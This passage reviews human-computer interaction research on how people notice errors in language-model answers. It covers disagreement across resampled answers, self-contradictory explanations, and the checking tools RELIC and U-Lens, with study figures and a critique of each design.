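The interviews suggest people interpreted disagreement in opposite ways. One participant who saw varied answers to the riddle concluded the model "has no idea what it's talking about." Another, who had the lightbulb question, thought the varied answers showed the model was "really knowledgeable," whether or not all the facts were true. A third said more answers showed more knowledge and made the model easier to trust. Average trust may barely change if some people lose trust and others gain it.

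Agreement was persuasive here too. A participant who always got the same main answer about Jupiter said they wouldn't even check Google.

The riddle shows that the majority answer can be wrong. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. Of the ten answers shown in the paper, eight start by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa.

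However, five of those eight answers also state that Keira's brother must be younger than her, which contradicts their opening sentence. A reader could have spotted the error in any of the five without seeing the other answers.

### Contradictions inside one answer

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of contradiction in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted them twice. People who noticed contradictions often asked follow-up questions to resolve them.

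The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight factual questions from a set of 12, each with two possible answers. Fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered each of the 12 correctly. An AI assistant called Theta suggested an answer to each question, and half its answers were wrong. Half the answers came with an explanation, and half came with three links to sources. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

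GPT-4o had written explanations for both the right and the wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction:

- Theta claimed that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half.
- It claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
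- It claimed that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but then mentioned that echidnas don't either.

None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves. The first figure below is calculated from the published averages.

| What came with the wrong answer | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% |
| Explanation without a contradiction | 83% |
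| Explanation with a contradiction | 70% |

People accepted wrong answers about 14 percentage points less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it didn't (p = 0.002). But this drop did little more than offset the extra trust that explanations created. Most people still accepted the wrong answer, even though the evidence against it was in the same paragraph.

The comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the contradictions appeared in only three questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less believable anyway. No right answer came with a contradiction, so the experiment also can't show whether contradictions help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A right answer with a contradictory explanation might lose just as much trust.

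A follow-up experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that how people respond to a contradiction also depends on how they think of AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) varied the correctness and consistency of explanations. People who first watched a short video presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on contradictory answers.

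The main results of Kim and colleagues' experiment do allow a comparison of right and wrong answers. The discrimination column is calculated from their averages.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
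| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sounded more plausible. Adding an explanation made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Adding sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10, even though people opened a link in just 26% of the cases where they could. When people saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers only 1 point less often than when they saw the answer alone.

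### How the two cues differ

If an answer contradicts itself, at least one of its statements must be false. If it only contradicts a resampled answer, it may still be right. Readers can also find an internal contradiction without resampling, and it can expose an error that the model repeats in every sample. For example, if a model gave the same wrong answer about Brazil every time, with the same population figures, the samples would agree with each other, but each would still contradict itself.

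But many wrong answers contain no contradiction, because later text tends to fit an earlier mistake. Nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were consistent, even though the researchers had GPT-4o argue for false conclusions. Resampling can reveal an error in a coherent answer if the model doesn't repeat the error.

Readers also have to notice a contradiction for it to help. Noticing the one about Brazil requires dividing two numbers, and in a long technical answer the conflicting statements could be pages apart. Kim and colleagues suggest having software detect and highlight contradictions. Lee and colleagues similarly propose highlights that gradually reveal where two resampled answers differ.

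## RELIC and U-Lens, two tools that guide checking

RELIC and U-Lens are research prototypes that help readers check long answers. RELIC compares an answer with 20 resampled versions and shows which facts differ. U-Lens lists the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong, with a reason and a suggested check for each.

### Why readers struggle to compare answers themselves

Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) began *RELIC* by interviewing five regular users of language models: a journalist, two doctoral students in business and two language-technology researchers. Each answered questions using texts that an OpenAI model generated about people or organizations. They worked in OpenAI's playground, where they could see token probabilities and regenerate the texts.

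Four of them looked at the token probabilities, and all four agreed that they couldn't judge from these alone how sure the model was of a statement. One said that a low probability might reflect only the choice between "footballer" and "football player". Another trusted a statement only if all its relevant tokens had high probabilities. This person still found the colours useful for a first impression, because a text with many marked tokens was probably made up.

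Comparing several texts was hard work. All five people generated up to five texts per question, but they couldn't compare more than about three. One said they would pick three at random even if they had ten, and was inclined to trust the model if the first three agreed. This is a weak test because a wrong answer that the model gives 80% of the time will appear in all three texts about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

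They also disagreed about what counts as a warning. Two people would accept a claim if more texts supported it than contradicted it. One person rejected a claim if any text contradicted it but didn't mind if some texts left it out. Another distrusted claims that appeared in only a few texts. The eyewitness research suggests tolerating omissions more readily than contradictions.

### How RELIC finds the competing facts

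RELIC does the comparison for the reader in five steps:

1. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, writes the answer that the reader will see, then 20 more answers to the same prompt.
2. InstructGPT splits the displayed answer into claims. A single sentence about the footballer Rodrigo Hernández contains at least five, including his nationality, his position and his club.
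3. A smaller model compares each claim with the other answers and decides whether each one supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The share that support the claim is its *consistency score*.
4. InstructGPT turns the claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?", and another small model looks for a reply in each of the other answers.
5. The software groups replies with the same meaning, as semantic entropy does, and counts how many answers gave each one.

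Farquhar and colleagues also turn claims into questions, but they go back to the original model to ask each one. RELIC instead searches the answers it already has. This avoids generating new answers for every claim, but some of the existing answers may not mention the fact at all.

If 12 of the 20 answers say Rodrigo is Spanish, three say he is Portuguese and five don't mention his nationality, the consistency score is 0.6, even though only three answers contradict the claim. RELIC therefore shows contradictions and omissions separately. The bar above each key word has a blue part for answers that support it, an orange part for those that contradict it and an empty part for those that don't mention it. Clicking the bar opens a list of the alternatives, and choosing one shows the sentences that contain it. Readers can also select other text to question, or edit the answer and get new bars.

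Cheng and colleagues tested the consistency scores on 338 biographies written by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, in which people had already labelled each claim as true or false. The average AUROC was 0.86 for InstructGPT and 0.76 for ChatGPT. A low score did not reliably mean that a claim was false, because many true claims also lacked support. On average, only 56% of InstructGPT's other answers supported a true claim, compared with 16% for a false one. ChatGPT's figures were 63% and 28%.

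The researchers also checked the tenth of claims labeled false that had the most support, 300 in all. More than half were actually true and had been mislabeled by people. The other 128 were errors that the models tended to repeat, such as giving the actor Chadwick Boseman's birth year as 1977 instead of 1976. In 46 of them, the model had confused the person with someone else. RELIC would show many of these errors with mostly blue bars.

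### Checking the life of Don Featherstone

Ten people then used RELIC to check InstructGPT's biography of Don Featherstone, the American sculptor who designed the plastic pink flamingo. Cheng and colleagues describe the decisions of one participant, whom they call David.

| Claim in the biography | What the other answers contained | David's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1936 | Over half agreed; the alternatives ranged from 1920 to 1933 | Kept it |
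| Born in Leominster, Massachusetts | Strong agreement; one answer named Worcester | Shortened it to "Massachusetts" |
| Best known for the pink flamingo | All agreed | Kept it |
| Succeeded "after much trial and error" | None supported this detail | Kept it because it made sense |
| Entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2007 | Little support for the year | Deleted the year |

The birth year was right, but Featherstone was born in Worcester, not Leominster, where his employer, Union Products, made the flamingos. David suspected the birthplace was wrong because "Worcester" also appeared in the name of a school in one of the alternatives. Featherstone attended the school of the Worcester Art Museum, according to Fortune (2015). The list of alternatives gave David a reason to doubt Leominster, whereas a bar showing only the level of agreement would have reassured him.

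Deleting a doubtful detail can also leave a larger error in place. The usual account of Featherstone's life includes an Ig Nobel Prize, a humorous award, but no induction into the Hall of Fame, so the model may have invented the event as well as the year. Deleting the year makes the sentence vaguer and removes the orange bar that could prompt a check.

David also kept the phrase "after much trial and error", although none of the other answers supported it. The detail may be true, but he accepted it because it sounded plausible, a habit that error cues should help people resist.

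### Ten users and no comparison group

Other participants also made doubtful facts vaguer. One changed "2007" to "2000s" because all the alternative years were after 2000. Another accepted the birth year because it fitted Featherstone's age at later events in the biography. That is weak evidence, since the model could have written the later events to fit a wrong birth year.

One participant enjoyed editing the text until all the orange bars turned blue. This makes the text match what the model usually writes, but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. For example, replacing Worcester with Leominster would have turned an orange bar blue and introduced an error.

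Participants liked the tool. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 5.7 for ease of use and 5.9 for enjoyment, but only 4.6 for how confident they felt using it. Nine of the ten named the bars and lists of alternatives among the most useful parts. Four rarely used the separate list of claims. Everyone said they would never deliberately ask an ordinary chatbot the same question several times and compare the answers, so RELIC got them to look at evidence they would otherwise not have seen.

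The study can't show that RELIC helped participants catch more errors, because nobody checked the biography without it. Someone with plain text and a search engine might have found Featherstone's birthplace sooner. Cheng and colleagues also don't report how many errors participants found or how many true statements they deleted. Three participants asked for evidence from outside the model, and one of them had seen models make confident mistakes.

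### How U-Lens decides what to list

RELIC's readers still have to decide which of many bars to investigate. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make that choice easier. They first asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in AI-written biographies, accounts of historical events and scientific explanations. People marked words, sentences and whole passages, as well as conflicts between statements, such as a text saying both that something was first detected in 1968 and that people had observed it in 1054.

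Users wanted to respond to different problems in different ways. They would look up a date or name, ask the model to explain a vague statement, and regenerate or abandon a passage that seemed doubtful throughout. They didn't want to check everything, and they ignored some doubts that were unimportant or hard to resolve.

U-Lens therefore searches for *targets*, its term for parts of an answer that may need checking. It uses grammatical rules and a language model to pick out words or short phrases, sentences, and passages. It also looks for *relation targets*, which are statements that seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues similarly suggested that software should point out contradictions within an answer.

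The researchers trained a *calibrator* to score words, sentences and passages. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write 150 answers, which they divided into 7,059 items: 4,698 words or phrases, 1,975 sentences and 386 passages. GPT-5.4 then searched the web and labelled each item as supported or not. Unlike the edit model for code, which learned from programmers' corrections, this method can also learn from errors that people overlook.

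The calibrator uses six signals recorded while Qwen wrote the text, along with the type of item. The signals include the highest uncertainty of any token in the item, how uncertain its tokens are compared with others, and the item's length. The calibrator multiplies each signal by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a number *z*. It then calculates:

P(supported) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

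priority score = 1 − P(supported)

If *z* is −0.85, for example, the probability that the item is supported is 0.30 and its priority score is 0.70. U-Lens lists the items with the highest scores first and hides those that score below a threshold the user can change.

A priority score of 0.70 corresponds to roughly a 36% chance of error, not 70%, after correcting for how the calibrator was trained. Training gave supported and unsupported items equal total weight, although only about a fifth were unsupported. The scores are therefore better for ranking items than for showing readers how likely each one is to be wrong.

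Even the ranking was only moderately accurate. On 30 answers not used in training, the AUROC was 0.73 overall, 0.72 for words, 0.65 for sentences and 0.75 for passages. Relation targets bypass the calibrator and are prioritized by the extracting model's confidence that two statements conflict, so the list combines two kinds of score that may not be comparable.

Opening a target shows a card explaining what might be wrong and suggesting what to do, such as searching the web, asking another model or postponing a decision. For a claim about a person's birthplace, the card might suggest that the model has confused two locations. This gives the reader something specific to look for, but it is a model's guess, and U-Lens doesn't search the web when it writes the card.

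### Five checks each

Mei and colleagues compared U-Lens with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used both displays, in varying order and with different texts. They were preparing background material for a classmate and had to choose five things to check. For each check, they could open a relevant Wikipedia page, ask either of two models, defer judgment or rely on their own knowledge.

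| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Time per check, after choosing an action | 3.5 min | 2.7 min |
| Checks spent on correct text, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the classmate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

With U-Lens, people finished faster and wasted almost no checks on correct text. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one in the accuracy of their judgments. The analysis may have left out two of the 18 participants, because the published averages fit 16 people better than 18. For example, an average of 0.13 could be 2 divided by 16, but no whole number divided by 18 rounds to 0.13.

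The paper doesn't report how many errors people recognised, but the averages show the possible range. People using U-Lens made 3.63 correct judgments on average, of which at most 0.13 were about correct text, so they recognised at least 3.5 errors on average. People using sentence labels averaged 3.13 correct judgments, including any about correct text, so they recognised at most 3.13 errors on average. U-Lens users therefore recognised more errors on average, though the gap could be small enough to be due to chance. Some targets also overlap, so people might have counted the same error twice.

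People who found the right text to check didn't always reach the right verdict. About 97% of the items that people checked with U-Lens contained an error, so calling every item wrong would have been more accurate than the participants' verdicts, which were right 72.5% of the time. Participants could also conclude that an item was impossible to verify, which may account for some of the other verdicts.

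Both displays used the same calibrator, so different token signals don't explain the improvement with U-Lens. But the sentence labels relied on the calibrator's sentence scores, which were its least accurate, while U-Lens could also use its word and passage scores. U-Lens also added relation targets, explanations, a ranked list and suggested actions. Any of these differences might have caused the improvement.

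The experiment also had no condition without cues, so it shows that U-Lens worked better than sentence labels on several measures, but not that it worked better than plain text. The labels may have been a weak comparison, since participants complained that the labels often marked too many sentences. In dictation and code, simple marks brought no clear overall benefit over plain text, and in this experiment the labels could even have made people slower.

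### What made the list so accurate?

U-Lens performed much better in the experiment than expected from the calibrator's test results. The answers in the calibration data contained about 47 items each, about nine of them wrong. One participant mentioned a list of 12 targets. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the 12 highest-scoring items would include four or five wrong ones, or about 38%. In the experiment, 92% of the targets that people opened contained an error.

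The choice of texts may explain part of this gap. The researchers generated 150 new answers and picked 12, leaving out any that were nearly flawless or full of errors. People using sentence labels also made 65% of their checks on text with an error, although only about 25% of sentences in the calibrator's test were wrong. This suggests the chosen texts had more errors than usual or people were good at finding errors. Relation targets may also have improved the list, and a long target could count as wrong because of a single detail.

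In everyday use, the list would probably contain more correct text. People might then waste more checks and reject some true statements because the cards gave plausible reasons to doubt them. Half the participants said the cards changed or increased their suspicion, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about this risk because people using U-Lens hardly ever checked correct text.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a related problem when people verified AI answers against a document. AI-written explanations made them faster than having only the document, but also made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Showing relevant passages from the document was a better compromise on simple tasks. U-Lens's explanations give reasons to doubt the text, so the equivalent mistake would be to reject something true.

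### What ranking and suggested checks add

When a sentence is only marked, readers still have to work out which part is doubtful, whether it matters and how to check it. Most U-Lens users said it reduced this work. Seventeen of the 18 said the cards helped them identify the possible problem in a target, and several said the cards showed them that a single sentence contained multiple facts to check separately.

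Shortening the list seems to have helped more than ranking it. People opened about ten targets on average, and the first one they opened had an average rank of 5.4, compared with the 6.5 expected if they had chosen at random from a list of 12. They evidently didn't always start at the top, although 16 said that the list, scores or highlights helped them decide where to look. Since nearly everything they opened contained an error, the order made little difference to whether a check was worthwhile. It would matter more in a list with many false alarms.

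Each check took 0.87 minutes less with U-Lens, which accounted for 4.4 of the 6.5 minutes saved. All of this gain came after people had chosen an action. The time they spent choosing one did not differ significantly between the displays. On average, they completed a check on Wikipedia in 178 seconds with U-Lens and 247 seconds with sentence labels.

People followed the main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, but ten participants said the suggestions made it easier to decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page. To check a claim about a connection between two people, one participant looked up where each had worked, then whether any public record linked them.

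General warnings don't help users in this way. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes", which repeated what most of them already knew. Hedges may help more than general warnings because they apply to a particular answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined users' replies to AI answers in 489,283 exchanges. Hedges were generally associated with both requests for evidence or confirmation and disputes of the answer, and the association was slightly stronger for the requests. The hedges may not have caused these replies, since users who received hedged answers may have asked different questions. The records also don't show what users looked up elsewhere.

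### Errors outside the list

A short list saves time because people don't examine the rest of the answer, but they can miss errors there. Six of U-Lens's users worried about losing sight of the whole text or overlooking unmarked parts. One said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. Another hadn't read the unmarked text carefully and felt their understanding had become fragmented.

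By the estimate above, a list of the 12 highest-scoring items would leave out about half of the wrong ones. Errors with high token probabilities are especially likely to be missing, because the calibrator relies largely on token uncertainty. RELIC can similarly miss errors that repeat across samples, though its users can select any text and question it. U-Lens users can lower the threshold to see more targets, but this also flags more correct text.

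Ignoring the rest of the answer was reasonable in the experiment, where people had only five checks. It would be riskier for someone who had time to read everything, or who assumed that finishing the list meant the whole answer was safe. One participant said that, when not in a hurry, they would instead spend extra time looking for problems outside the marked text, so the tool could add work for such users.

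Mei and colleagues suggest making it clear what the system has and hasn't checked, and letting users switch between the list and a review of the full answer. They didn't measure how many errors people missed outside the list. An experiment could measure this by planting errors both in listed text and elsewhere, then comparing how many errors of each kind people find with U-Lens and with plain text. Vertanen and Kristensson made a similar comparison for underlined and unmarked errors in dictation.
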